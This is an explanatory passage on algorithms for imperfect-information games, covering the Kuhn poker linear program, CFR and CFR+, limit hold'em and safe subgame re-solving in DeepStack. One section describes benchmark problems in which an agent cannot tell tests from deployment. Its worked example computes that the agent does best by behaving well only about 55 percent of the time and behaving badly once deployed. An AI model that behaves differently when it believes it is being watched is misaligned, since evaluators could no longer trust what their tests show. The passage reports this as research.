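The result is a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities and can be solved in polynomial time. Dividing one weight by another recovers the behavioural strategy. For example, after checking with a Queen, she calls with probability x(check, call) / x(check), provided she sometimes checks.

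In longer games, the opponent may act again, so the limits on his earlier variables also include the variables for his later information sets. The program still grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

The saving is easiest to see when a player receives one of k signals and then chooses once between two acts. A pure strategy specifies an act for every signal, so each extra signal doubles the number of pure strategies. It adds only two sequences, one for each act, because a sequence contains choices from a single branch.

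| Information sets (k) | Pure strategies (2^k) | Sequences (2k + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 13 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 21 |
| 31 | 2,147,483,648 | 63 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 201 |

Romanovsky first obtained the result for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, in *Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matricial game* (1962). English-speaking researchers long overlooked his work. Von Stengel credits Koller and Megiddo with the next polynomial-time algorithm, in 1992. Their algorithm uses sequences for one player and pure strategies for the other. This can produce exponentially many inequalities, but the algorithm checks them only as needed.

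### Solving the game

The first player should never fold a King or call with a Jack, and she loses nothing by always checking first with a Queen. That leaves three probabilities to choose: J for betting with a Jack, Q for calling with a Queen after checking, and K for betting with a King.

The table gives the first player's payoff at each of the opponent's information sets, in sixths of a unit. Each entry already accounts for how likely she is to have reached that point with each card.

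| Opponent's situation | If he checks or folds | If he bets or calls |
|---|---|---|
| Jack, after a check | 2 − K | 1 + 3Q − 2K |
| Jack, after a bet | K | 2K |
| Queen, after a check | J − K | 1 + J − 2K |
| Queen, after a bet | J + K | 2K − 2J |
| King, after a check | J − 2 | J − 2 − Q |
| King, after a bet | J | −2J |

An opponent who knows her policy picks the smaller entry in each row. In four rows the same act is always at least as good for him, and the payoffs from those rows sum to −2 − Q. Her guaranteed expected payoff is therefore

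1/6 × [min(2 − K, 1 + 3Q − 2K) + min(J + K, 2K − 2J) − 2 − Q]

For a given K, the second minimum is largest when its two parts are equal, which happens at J = K/3. The best Q makes the two parts of the first minimum equal, so Q = (K + 1)/3. Substituting these values gives −1/18 for every K.

The first player thus has a family of optimal policies. She can bet with a King with any probability K, as long as she bluffs with a Jack with probability K/3 and calls with a Queen with probability (K + 1)/3. At one extreme, she never bets, and she calls with a Queen one third of the time. Kuhn shows that the opponent has only one optimal policy. He always bets or calls with a King, bets with a Jack one third of the time after a check, and calls with a Queen one third of the time. Otherwise he checks or folds.

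On average the first player loses one unit every 18 hands. Kuhn thinks a plausible reason is that she has to act first.

### Why a Jack has to bluff

Suppose the first player always bets with a King, so that her best rate of bluffing with a Jack is one third. She has drawn a Jack, and the opponent is following his optimal policy. If she bets, she loses 2 against a King. Against a Queen, she wins 1 with probability 2/3 and loses 2 with probability 1/3, for an average of 0. Since both cards are equally likely, betting is worth −1. Checking and then folding if he bets is also worth −1.

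The Jack branch alone gives her no reason to choose any particular bluffing rate. But the rate affects whether the opponent should call a bet when he holds a Queen, because he cannot tell whether she has a Jack or a King. If she never bluffs, he can fold every Queen, and her bets with a King win only 1 from a Queen instead of an average of 4/3. Her guaranteed payoff falls from −1/18 to −1/9. The Jack is still worth −1, so the whole loss comes from hands where she holds a King. If she always bluffs, he can call with every Queen, and her guaranteed payoff falls to −5/18.

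Her histories are therefore linked if the opponent adapts to her policy. He may have learned from earlier hands how often she bets with each card, so this doesn't require a predictor. If his policy were fixed, the links would disappear, and she could condition on her card and choose the best act against his known calling rate.

The linear program handles the links because it chooses all the weights together. J and K appear in the same row for an opponent who holds a Queen and faces a bet, so the solution reflects how bluffing with a Jack affects the return from betting with a King. The guaranteed payoff is a sum of minimums of linear functions, so it is concave. Any local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum, so the search cannot get stuck at a poor policy the way it can with imperfect recall.

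Trying every combination of acts at the six linked histories would take 64 runs and would miss policies that randomise. The linear program avoids this because the opponent responds only to sums of weights at his own information sets, whereas an arbitrary predictor could respond to her whole policy.

The argument also depends on the game being zero-sum. Von Stengel shows that other two-player games lead to a linear complementarity problem of similar size, for which no general polynomial-time method is known.

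### When the tree is too large

The program's size is proportional to the written-out tree, which may be enormous. Kuhn notes that ordinary poker has 2,598,960 possible five-card hands. If players received such hands but kept his betting rules, each would have about 10 million sequences, compared with about 10^1,564,730 pure strategies. But the tree would still contain about 4 × 10^12 deals and five times as many endings, unless equivalent hands were merged.

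The number of sequences also grows quickly with the length of the game. An agent that takes one of two acts at each step, sees one of two observations, and remembers both has 683 sequences over five steps and about 7 × 10^11 over twenty. For large poker games, researchers therefore use methods that reduce regret at each information set separately.

The program also needs perfect recall. If a player forgets whether she chose L or R, both sequences lead to the same information set, so she must choose A with the same probability after each. This requires x(L, A)/x(L) = x(R, A)/x(R), which is not a linear constraint. Without perfect recall, the problem is NP-hard in general, even for a single agent.

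### Forgetting only one's own acts

Some forgetful agents, such as those with A-loss recall, can still find their best policy efficiently. An agent has A-loss recall if everything it forgets can be traced to forgetting its own acts. More exactly, for any two points in an information set, the agent's past acts are either identical or first differ at an information set where it took different acts. The agent may forget which act it took there, but it never forgets what it has learned about chance events.

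An agent that records its observations but not its own acts has this kind of memory. Forgetting its acts does not make a single agent worse off, because without absent-mindedness some optimal policy is pure, and an agent following a pure policy can work out its past acts from the policy and its observations. Polynomial-time algorithms for such problems already existed when Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) asked which other forgetful games could be converted into this form.

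One of their examples has two teammates, Alice and Bob, who each choose heads or tails after the roll of a three-sided die numbered 0, 1 and 2. They win if their choices match on an even number or differ on an odd one. If neither sees the roll or the other's choice, the team, treated as one player, forgets only Alice's choice, so it has A-loss recall. The best they can do is always match, which wins two thirds of the time.

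Now suppose Alice can tell a 2 from the other numbers, while Bob still sees nothing. The team no longer has A-loss recall, because by Bob's turn it has forgotten something about the die. Letting Bob choose first restores A-loss recall, because the team then forgets only Bob's choice. The order does not affect the result, since neither player sees the other's choice. Swapping the turns only reorders the factors in each product of the utility polynomial. Gimbert and colleagues give an algorithm that finds such a reordering, or shows that none exists, in time proportional to the size of the game.

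Reordering fails if Bob can see Alice's coin but not the die. The team can instead have Bob state in advance what he would do on seeing heads and on seeing tails. Alice then makes her choice without hearing his answers. Only one of his answers ends up mattering, and the new game has twice as many endings as the original.

The same idea converts every forgetful game without absent-mindedness, but in the worst case the player has to state a whole pure policy, with an act for every information set. Gimbert and colleagues construct games whose size grows no faster than n², but whose smallest equivalents with A-loss recall grow at least as fast as 2^n.

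In a zero-sum game, A-loss recall is less helpful to a player who needs to randomise, because she cannot deduce from her policy which act she randomly chose. Finding her best behavioural strategy is NP-hard even if her opponent has perfect recall. If she has perfect recall and only her opponent has A-loss recall, she can find her best strategy in polynomial time.

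## Limit hold'em: building a whole strategy from local regrets

The linear program that solves Kuhn poker needs too much memory when applied to the poker games people play for money. The smallest of these is heads-up limit Texas hold'em, in which two players each hold two private cards and bet fixed amounts over four rounds. It has 3.19 × 10^14 information sets, and efficient linear-programming methods need memory that grows with the square of that number. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which needs memory that grows only in proportion to the number of information sets. CFR makes repeated passes over the game and adjusts each player's policy separately at every information set.

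### Regret matching

Suppose an agent chooses among the same acts every round, then learns what each act would have earned that round. Its regret for an act is the total it would have earned by always choosing that act, minus its own expected total. Under regret matching, the agent chooses each act with probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero. If no regret is positive, it gives every act the same probability.

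Regrets of 3, 1 and −2 therefore lead to probabilities of 3/4, 1/4 and 0. If the three acts then turn out to be worth 0, 4 and 2, the agent's expected payoff for the round is 1, and its regrets change by −1, 3 and 1. They are now 2, 4 and −1, so the next probabilities are 1/3, 2/3 and 0.

The rule limits regret because the changes, weighted by the old positive regrets, sum to zero: 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The sum of the squared positive regrets can therefore grow by no more than the sum of the squared changes. Here it grows from 10 to 20, and the limit is 10 + 1 + 9 + 1 = 21. With |A| acts whose payoffs differ by at most L in any round, no regret can exceed L√(|A|T) after T rounds. The limit on average regret per round therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, however the payoffs vary within that range.

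If two players in a zero-sum game use such a rule against each other and neither has an average regret above ε, their average policies form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither can gain more than 2ε by switching policies. The guarantee applies only to the average policies, because the policies on individual rounds may keep cycling.

A player who treated each pure policy as a single act would again have to store exponentially many regrets, one for each policy. Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and only 288 information sets, has more than 10^86 pure policies.

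### Counterfactual value

CFR runs regret matching separately at each information set, with counterfactual values as the payoffs. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, give a formula for the counterfactual value of act a at information set I. In slightly different notation, it is

v(I, a) = Σ_z π_others(z) · π_own(z after a) · u(z)

The sum runs over the endings z that can follow a at I, and u(z) is the player's payoff at z. The first factor is the probability that chance and the opponent make all their moves on the path to z. The second is the probability that the player makes all her own moves on that path after a. The formula omits the probabilities of her moves before I, which is equivalent to assuming that she always makes the moves needed to reach I.

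Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker holds a Queen, has checked and now faces a bet. Both players start by choosing every act with probability 1/2. The deals Queen-Jack and Queen-King each have probability 1/6, and the opponent bets half the time, so each case has a weight of 1/12. Calling wins 2 against the Jack and loses 2 against the King, for a counterfactual value of 0. Folding loses 1 in both cases, for a value of −1/6. Her current policy is worth −1/12, so her regret is 1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding. On the next pass she always calls here.

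The first pass also shows that betting with a Queen is better for her than checking, so on the second pass she never checks with one. If the update at this decision were weighted by her own probability of reaching it, the update would now stop. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that leaving that probability out keeps the updates going at rarely visited information sets. Meanwhile, the opponent has also updated his strategy and always bets after a check if he has a Jack or a King. Calling is still worth 0, but folding is now worth −1/3.

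The average policy does take the player's own probability of reaching I into account. If σ_t(I, a) is the probability of choosing a at I on pass t, the average is

Σ_t π_own,t(I) · σ_t(I, a) / Σ_t π_own,t(I)

In the example, the first pass has a weight of 1/2 and the second has a weight of 0. After two passes, her average probability of calling is therefore 1/2, and not the 3/4 that a plain average would give. (This is the same as averaging the realisation weights of the sequence form.)

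### Why local regrets are enough

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's total regret is at most the sum of her positive local regrets:

R ≤ Σ_I max(R(I), 0)

R is her regret for not having used the best single policy throughout, and R(I) is the largest regret for any act at I. The result holds whatever the opponent does.

One way to prove this is to take any fixed pure policy and change the player's current policy into it, one information set at a time, starting with the earliest decisions. When we reach I, she already follows the fixed policy before I and still follows her current policy after it. Changing her act at I alters her expected utility by

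(1 if the fixed policy plays towards I, otherwise 0) × (v of the fixed policy's act at I − v of her current policy at I)

The first factor is the same on every pass, and the second, added up over all passes, is her regret for that act at I. Each information set therefore contributes either nothing or a local regret, so the total cannot exceed the sum of the positive local regrets. The proof depends on perfect recall because the first factor could differ between the decision points in I if they didn't all follow the same earlier acts of hers.

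Combining this theorem with the limit for regret matching gives the convergence rate. A player's average regret after T passes is at most

Δ · N · √|A| / √T

where Δ is the range of payoffs, N is the number of her information sets and |A| is the largest number of acts at any of them. Halving this limit takes four times as many passes. For Kuhn poker it is about 34/√T, so guaranteeing an average regret below 0.01 would take more than 11 million passes. CFR usually converges much faster than this.

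The weights in the counterfactual values are ex ante probabilities, which CFR never rescales. Rescaling them, as an updateful agent does, would not change which act is best on a single pass, just as in the weather example. But regrets accumulate over many passes. In the Kuhn example, the probability that the others lead to this point rises from 1/6 on the first pass to 1/3 on the second. Rescaling would give both passes equal weight, so the local regrets would no longer add up to a limit on the whole policy's regret.

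CFR accounts for links between histories through the opponent's updates. If the first player stops bluffing with a Jack, the opponent's regret for calling with a Queen falls and he starts to fold. Bluffing then has a higher counterfactual value on later passes. Neither player has to work out this connection, because each pass recalculates the values using the other player's latest policy. Each pass also covers branches that the players currently avoid, though versions that deal random cards on each pass cover the branches over many passes. CFR therefore finds a whole policy without listing the alternatives or restricting itself to the branch a player has reached.

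This also works for counterfactual mugging if the game tree represents Omega's prediction as a second decision point in the same information set as Omega's request. The counterfactual value of paying then equals its ex ante value, $45. But CFR takes the information sets as given, so it cannot show whether this tree is the right way to describe the problem.

### The hold'em solution

Zinkevich and colleagues first applied CFR to a simplified version of limit hold'em, which treated similar hands as identical and had about 57 million information sets. Two billion passes with randomly dealt cards took less than 14 days on four processors. They measured the result by its exploitability, which is how much it loses on average to an opponent who plays the best reply. Within the simplified game, this was 2.2 thousandths of a big blind per hand. (The big blind is a compulsory opening bet. A player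 who always folds loses 750 thousandths.)

A policy that is nearly optimal in a simplified game can still be weak in the real one. The 2008 version of Hyperborean, a program from the University of Alberta, had an exploitability of 267 thousandths. The 2009 version used a finer simplification but solved it in separate pieces, and its exploitability rose to 441 thousandths.

*Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (Tammelin, 2014) introduced CFR+, the variant that made the full game manageable. CFR+ goes through the whole tree on every pass, updates the players in turn and gives later passes more weight in the average. Its most important change is to reset negative regrets to zero. In the earlier example, it would have stored the regret of −2 as 0. The three regrets after the round would then be 2, 4 and 1, and the third act would immediately get a probability of 1/7 instead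 of having to wait until its accumulated regret rose above zero.

CFR+ has the same guaranteed rate as CFR but is usually much faster. In a version of matching pennies with uneven payoffs, Tammelin and colleagues found that CFR needed 3,539 passes to bring exploitability down to 0.001, while CFR+ needed 343. (*Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) later found a gap in the convergence proof for players who update in turn, and repaired it.)

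Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, used CFR+ to essentially solve the game. After they merged positions that differ only in how the suits are labeled, 1.38 × 10^13 information sets remained. Even if each allowed only two acts, the number of ways to choose one act at every information set would have more than four trillion digits. According to their extended 2017 account, a cluster of 200 computers made 1,579 passes at about an hour each. The computation took 68.5 days, equivalent to 900 years on a single processor core. Compression reduced the storage from 262 terabytes to 10.9.

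The theoretical limit on regret grows with the number of information sets and is useless after so few passes, so Bowling and colleagues calculated the best reply to their policy directly. That reply would win 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. They kept the policy from the final pass because the average policy was more exploitable, even though the theoretical guarantee covers only the average.

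"Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved" calls a game essentially solved if a lifetime of play could not show, with 95 percent confidence, that the solution is inexact. It assumes an opponent who always makes the best reply and plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over a lifetime has a standard deviation of about 0.64 thousandths of a big blind. An advantage of less than 1 thousandth of a big blind per hand is too small to detect reliably, because the opponent would still have at least a 1 in 20 chance of finishing behind.

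The solution guarantees a result from the start of the game. In chess or checkers, a stronger solution would also secure the proper value from every later position. Bowling and colleagues point out that this stronger kind is not well defined for poker, because a position in the middle of a hand has no unique value.

### Faster versions

Later variants change how regrets accumulate. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) showed that CFR+ does relatively poorly when some acts are very bad mistakes, which cause large regrets on a single pass. It introduced variants that give passes different weights, and one of these variants beat CFR+ in every game it tested.

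Another variant, predictive regret matching+, adds a forecast of the next payoffs to the regrets before choosing. It does best on most benchmarks but can still converge at the slow rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) traces the slow rate to shrinking regrets. When the regrets are small, one round's payoffs can change the policy abruptly, which makes forecasting harder for the opponent. The paper's version prevents the overall size of the regrets from falling and converges at a rate of 1/T, so halving the error takes only twice as many rounds.

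That version has to evaluate the game twice per round. Sullins and Kash (2026) proved in *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* that one evaluation is enough if the forecast is the previous round's payoffs, and that the players can also take turns updating. For game trees, both results require an equilibrium in which every information set can be reached.

In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to automate the search for variants. AlphaEvolve has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the highest-scoring versions. After 1,000 passes, the variant it found had lower exploitability than seven established ones in 15 of 18 games. Much of its complexity helped only on the four games used to develop it, and a stripped-down version did slightly better on the others. One feature they kept was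 leaving the first 500 passes out of the average.

Other researchers have made each pass faster. Li and Huang (2026), in *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, divided the work among processor cores and made it about 3.3 times as fast. A pass over a tree with more than a billion histories took about 50 milliseconds on one desktop machine. *GPU-CFR* (2026) reported an 80-fold speed-up on graphics processors.

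### Where the guarantee lapses

With more than two players, or with payoffs that do not sum to zero, a player with perfect recall can still keep her own regret low, but low regret no longer ensures that the average policies form an equilibrium. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) notes that it leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over combinations of policies in which no player would gain by committing in advance to a fixed policy of her own.

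If the numbered copies play their game repeatedly and alternate between A–B and B–A, they win every time and have no regret. But each copy's average policy is to choose A half the time, and two copies that do this independently win only half the time.

CFR variants often do well in larger games anyway. In three-player Leduc poker, the one that AlphaEvolve found brought exploitability below 0.001.

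With imperfect recall, the regret theorem fails. In the coin problem, naming $10 on both heads and tails is a local equilibrium, so the agent's positive local regrets sum to zero. But its total regret is $10 per round, because naming $20 on both would earn $10 more.

Counterfactual values also become hard to define. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that the definition relies on the player acting to reach the information set, and it is unclear whether an absent-minded player should aim to reach it once or several times. CFR still has guarantees for some mild forms of forgetting.

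### Sixty-one forgetful problems

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether regret matching, used without CFR, is useful for forgetful agents. At each information set, they used the slopes of the utility polynomial as the payoffs. They aimed to find a first-order optimal policy, which is a causal equilibrium of the kind described for the absent-minded driver.

The benchmark has 61 problems, with trees ranging from 86 to about 23 million nodes. In 23 of the problems, the agent searches a network for hidden groups of suitable candidates but, for privacy, forgets which unsuitable ones it has already checked. Another 18 are random trees. The other 20 involve an agent that cannot distinguish a test from real deployment and forgets any earlier tests.

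In one small example of this last type, an evaluator runs a test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent behaves well, runs a second one with the same probability. An agent that behaves badly in a test gets 0. Once deployed, it gets 10 for behaving badly and 1 for behaving well. If it behaves well with probability g, its expected utility is

U(g) = (0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g)

The best policy is to behave well about 55 percent of the time, which is worth 2.43. Always behaving badly is worth 2 and is also a causal equilibrium, because a small increase in g would lower the agent's utility.

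The main comparison was with projected gradient descent, which here takes a step that follows the gradient of utility upward, then moves the policy to the nearest valid set of probabilities. The other methods included AMSGrad, which adapts its step sizes, and Gurobi, a commercial program that searches for the global optimum. Each run had a limit of 6,000 iterations and four hours, or twelve hours for three of the largest problems. Tewolde and colleagues ran every method except Gurobi from 12 random starting points and took the median. They used the best of four step sizes for gradient descent and the best of 27 settings for AMSGrad, while regret matching has no settings to tune.

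| Method | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it had the best value | Average rank for convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% | 8.00 |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% | 5.08 |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% | 3.35 |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% | 2.80 |
| Regret matching+ | 90.2% | 70.5% | 2.70 |
| Predictive regret matching+ | 80.3% | 70.5% | 3.99 |

(Ties count as best, and a lower rank is better.)

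Tewolde and colleagues conclude that regret matching often converges orders of magnitude faster than gradient descent. The differences were largest on problems that gradient descent did not finish. On a search problem with 86,000 nodes, regret matching+ converged in about two minutes, while gradient descent was well short of the required precision when it stopped. On the largest random tree, which both methods finished, regret matching+ took 23 minutes and gradient descent took 3 hours 37 minutes. Gradient descent was faster on a few problems.

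Prediction, which usually helps in zero-sum games, made regret matching+ slower here. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that prediction helps against an adapting opponent but may not help a single agent search for a maximum.

Converging quickly does not guarantee a good policy. Regret matching+ found the global optimum in all 14 of the search and testing problems that Gurobi finished. Random trees were harder, and on one with about 12,000 nodes, regret matching+ stopped at 0.93 in less than half a second, while Gurobi took more than an hour to find the optimum of 1.00.

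Regret matching can also overshoot. In the small testing example, suppose the starting policy is to behave well 90 percent of the time. Only behaving badly has positive regret, so the next policy is always to behave badly, and the method stays there with a utility of 2. Gradient descent with small steps would reach 2.43 from the same start. Tewolde and colleagues construct other problems in which gradient descent gets stuck and regret matching finds the optimum, and some in which both can end up arbitrarily far below the optimum.

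## Re-solving part of a poker game during play

Bowling and colleagues could store a complete policy for limit hold'em because the players bet fixed amounts. In no-limit hold'em, a player can bet any whole number of chips up to all she has. The two-player version that researchers use has about 10^161 decision points, compared with about 10^13 in limit hold'em, so no program can visit them all even once.

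A chess program handles a huge game tree by analysing only what can follow the current position. A poker program cannot safely do the same, because its best act may depend on parts of the tree that play can no longer reach. Most no-limit programs have therefore worked in two stages. Before play, they compute a complete but rough policy, called a blueprint, by solving a simplified game that treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes. During play, they compute a more detailed policy for the current subgame, which contains everything that can follow the public events so far, for every combination of private cards.

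### The Coin Toss game

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a small zero-sum game to show why a player cannot solve a subgame in isolation. Player 1 sees how a fair coin landed, and player 2 does not. Player 1 can sell the coin, which gains her $0.50 if it landed heads and loses her $0.50 if it landed tails. Or she can play, in which case player 2 guesses how the coin landed. She wins $1 if his guess is wrong and loses $1 if it is right.

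Let q be the probability that player 2 guesses heads. Playing is then worth 1 − 2q to player 1 if the coin landed heads and 2q − 1 if it landed tails. If she always takes the better option, her average payoff is

½ × [max(0.5, 1 − 2q) + max(−0.5, 2q − 1)]

When q is 1/4, selling and playing are equally good for her whether the coin lands heads or tails, and her average payoff is zero. If q is lower, she gains by playing when she has heads, and if it is higher, by playing when she has tails. Player 2's only optimal policy is therefore to guess heads with probability 1/4.

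This answer depends on the sale values. If tails sold for $0.50 and heads for −$0.50, player 2 should guess heads with probability 3/4. In general, if heads sells for s and tails for −s, he should guess heads with probability (1 − s)/2. The guessing subgame is the same in every case, and player 1 can no longer sell by the time player 2 guesses.

Player 2 also cannot work out how often to guess heads by conditioning on player 1's decision to play. In equilibrium, if she plays at all, she plays equally often with heads and tails. Player 2 then considers both sides equally likely, so every guess has the same expected payoff. As with bluffing in Kuhn poker, nothing within the branch favours one probability of guessing heads over another.

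### Unsafe re-solving

Suppose the blueprint for Coin Toss is poor. Player 1 plays 3/4 of the time with heads and 1/2 of the time with tails. Player 2 guesses heads half the time and tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits, which pays Player 1 $1. Against Player 2's policy, playing earns Player 1 an average of $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails. Her best reply is to sell heads and play tails, for an average of $0.50.

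Unsafe re-solving assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. It conditions on having reached the subgame and finds the best policy from there. Here, player 2 calculates that the coin landed heads with probability 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5), or 60 percent, so he always guesses heads. If player 1 does follow the blueprint, he now wins an average of $0.20 each time she plays, instead of losing $0.20. But she can sell whenever the coin lands heads and play whenever it lands tails, which raises her average to $0.75, so re-solving has made player 2's policy more exploitable than the blueprint.

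The problem remains even when the blueprint is perfect. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors in which the second player moves after the first without seeing her choice. If she chooses each option a third of the time, every reply has an expected payoff of zero. A program that re-solves the second player's part of the game may therefore have him always play rock, which she can beat by switching to paper.

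### Three safe methods

A re-solving method is safe if the new policy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. Burch and colleagues designed the first such method. For each private hand the opponent might hold, the program records her counterfactual value, which is what she could get in the subgame if she had played to reach it. It then solves a modified game:

1. Chance deals the cards according to how likely the players would be to reach the subgame with them if the opponent had tried to get there.
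2. The opponent sees her hand and chooses whether to stop or continue. If she stops, she receives the recorded value for that hand.
3. If she continues, the players play the subgame as usual.

The program can always limit its opponent to the recorded values by repeating its blueprint, so in any solution she gets no more than the recorded value from continuing, whatever her hand. This makes the whole policy safe, because her best reply at each earlier decision depends on the values that follow it. None of those has risen, so her value at the start of the game cannot rise either.

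In Coin Toss, the recorded values are $0 for heads and $0.50 for tails. Leaving forfeits aside, player 2 can meet both limits with any q from 1/2 to 3/4. Always guessing heads would fail, since playing after tails would then be worth $1. But the blueprint is also a solution, so the method may not improve on it. Burch and colleagues developed the method partly to save memory. A program can discard its policy for a subgame, keep only the values at the top, and later reconstruct a policy that is just as good. They calculated that a related method could solve limit hold'em in less than 16 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of the space the complete policy takes up.

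*Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games* (Moravcik, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) introduces maxmargin, a method that looks for the largest improvement that holds against every opposing hand. The margin for a hand is its recorded value minus its value under the new policy, and maxmargin maximises the smallest margin. If the opponent's best reply enters the subgame, exploitability falls by at least an amount proportional to the smallest margin. In Coin Toss, the margins are 2q − 1 for heads and 1.5 − 2q for tails. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at q = 5/8, and player 1's best average then falls to $0.375.

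Neither method accounts for what the opponent gave up to enter the subgame. With heads, player 1 could have sold for $0.50, but playing against the blueprint is worth $0 to her. Brown and Sandholm call this difference a gift. Their method, reach subgame solving, adds the gift to the recorded value, because player 2 can let the value of playing heads rise to $0.50 without giving her a reason to play instead of selling. The margin for heads becomes 2q − 0.5, while the margin for tails is unchanged because playing tails was already her best option. The margins are now equal at q = 1/2, and the most she can average is $0.25.

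The program must not use the same gift twice. Suppose that after player 1 chooses to play, a public coin toss sends the players to one of two identical guessing games. Player 2 could let heads be worth $1 to player 1 in one of them, because she reaches that game only half the time. But if he does the same in the other, playing heads is worth $1 overall and she no longer sells. Re-solving whichever subgame comes up amounts to having a policy for both, so player 2 has to divide the gift between them even though he will only play one.

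Even with gifts, player 2 does not reach the optimum, because the recorded values come from a poor blueprint. Suppose he instead knew what playing would be worth to player 1 against his best possible policy, which is $0.50 with heads and −$0.50 with tails. If he used these values as the limits, the only solution would be to guess heads with probability 1/4.

| Method | Information used from outside the reached branch | Probability of guessing heads | Player 1's best average |
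|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | – | 1/2, with forfeits | $0.50 |
| Unsafe re-solving | Player 1's assumed policy | 1 | $0.75 |
| Safe re-solving | Her value for each side of the coin | 1/2 to 3/4, or the blueprint | $0.25 to $0.50 |
| Maxmargin | The same values | 5/8 | $0.375 |
| Reach maxmargin | The same values, plus what she gave up by not selling | 1/2 | $0.25 |
| Safe re-solving with ideal values | Her value for each side against his best policy | 1/4 | $0 |

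One number for each opposing hand is enough because player 2's acts in the subgame affect the rest of the game only by making it more or less attractive for player 1 to enter the subgame. These numbers would not be enough if a predictor responded to arbitrary details of player 2's policy.

### How the methods perform in poker

A program does not have the ideal values, but it can estimate them well from a rough blueprint. In a two-round poker game, Brown and Sandholm solved a simplification only 0.02 percent of the size of the full game. The resulting policy for the first player was poor, and a perfect opponent could win 112 thousandths of a big blind per hand against it. If both players played perfectly, the second player would win only about 37 thousandths, and the simplification's estimate of that figure was close, at 35. Brown and Sandholm prove that if every estimate is within Δ of the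 ideal value, a version of maxmargin that uses the estimates is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best policy that can be reached by changing only the subgames. Unlike the original maxmargin, this version is not guaranteed to do at least as well as the blueprint.

They then measured exploitability, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, on games small enough for them to compute a perfect reply. Each column heading is the number of groups the blueprint used to sort hands in the last betting round.

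| Method | Two betting rounds, 2,000 groups | Two betting rounds, 30,000 groups | Three betting rounds, 20,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 165.2 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe re-solving | 38.2 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Safe re-solving | 101.7 | 23.1 | 251.8 |
| Maxmargin | 77.9 | 19.5 | 234.4 |
| Reach maxmargin | 72.2 | 18.8 | 233.5 |
| Reach with estimated values | 38.5 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

(The last method also allows for errors in the estimates.)

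Unsafe re-solving beat every method with a full safety guarantee in two of these three tests. It can work partly because the opponent may have many ways to exploit a flawed policy within the subgame, so solving the subgame already protects against them. Coin Toss lacks this protection because player 1 has no further moves after choosing to play. A better blueprint also did not make unsafe re-solving more reliable. Increasing the number of groups from 2,000 to 30,000 cut the blueprint's exploitability to a quarter but made the unsafe policy ten times as exploitable.

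Burch and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Leduc hold'em. Against the blueprint, the unsafe method won about 0.004 chips per hand more than theirs. But it was exploitable for 0.39 chips per hand, about the same as the blueprint, while their method reduced this to between 0.23 and 0.29. A player with reliable information about how the opponent reached the current point in the game may reasonably prefer the unsafe method.

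### DeepStack

A program can also re-solve from the first move and never store a complete policy. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) calls this continual re-solving. At each decision, the program computes a policy for the rest of the game, uses it for one act and discards it. It carries forward only two lists. One is its own range, the probability of each hand it could hold, given how it would have played that hand so far. The other is a limit on the opponent's counterfactual value for each hand she could hold.

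DeepStack keeps track of hands it does not hold, because the opponent cannot see its cards and its bets with one hand affect how she should respond to its bets with another. After its own act, DeepStack updates its range by Bayes' rule and takes new opponent values from the policy it has just computed. After new public cards, it removes impossible hands from its range and looks up the values for those cards. After an opponent's act, it changes neither the range nor the values. It does not need to estimate which hands she would have bet, because the old values still limit what she can gain.

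Looking ahead to the end of the game would take too long, so DeepStack usually stops at the end of the betting round. A neural network then estimates the value of every hand for both players. The researchers trained one network on 10 million random situations after the fourth public card and another on 1 million after the third. They also proved that exploitability falls towards zero as the network's errors shrink and the program spends more time on each re-solve. The guarantee does not cover the version they entered in matches, which considered only a few bet sizes. That version looked at about 10 million decision points per re-solve and took less than five seconds on one graphics card.

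In November and December 2016, 33 professional players from 17 countries played 44,852 games against DeepStack. The researchers asked each to play 3,000 games within four weeks and offered the top three finishers prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. DeepStack won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per game, or 486 after a correction for luck. Professionals consider 50 a sizable margin. Eleven players completed all their games, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin.

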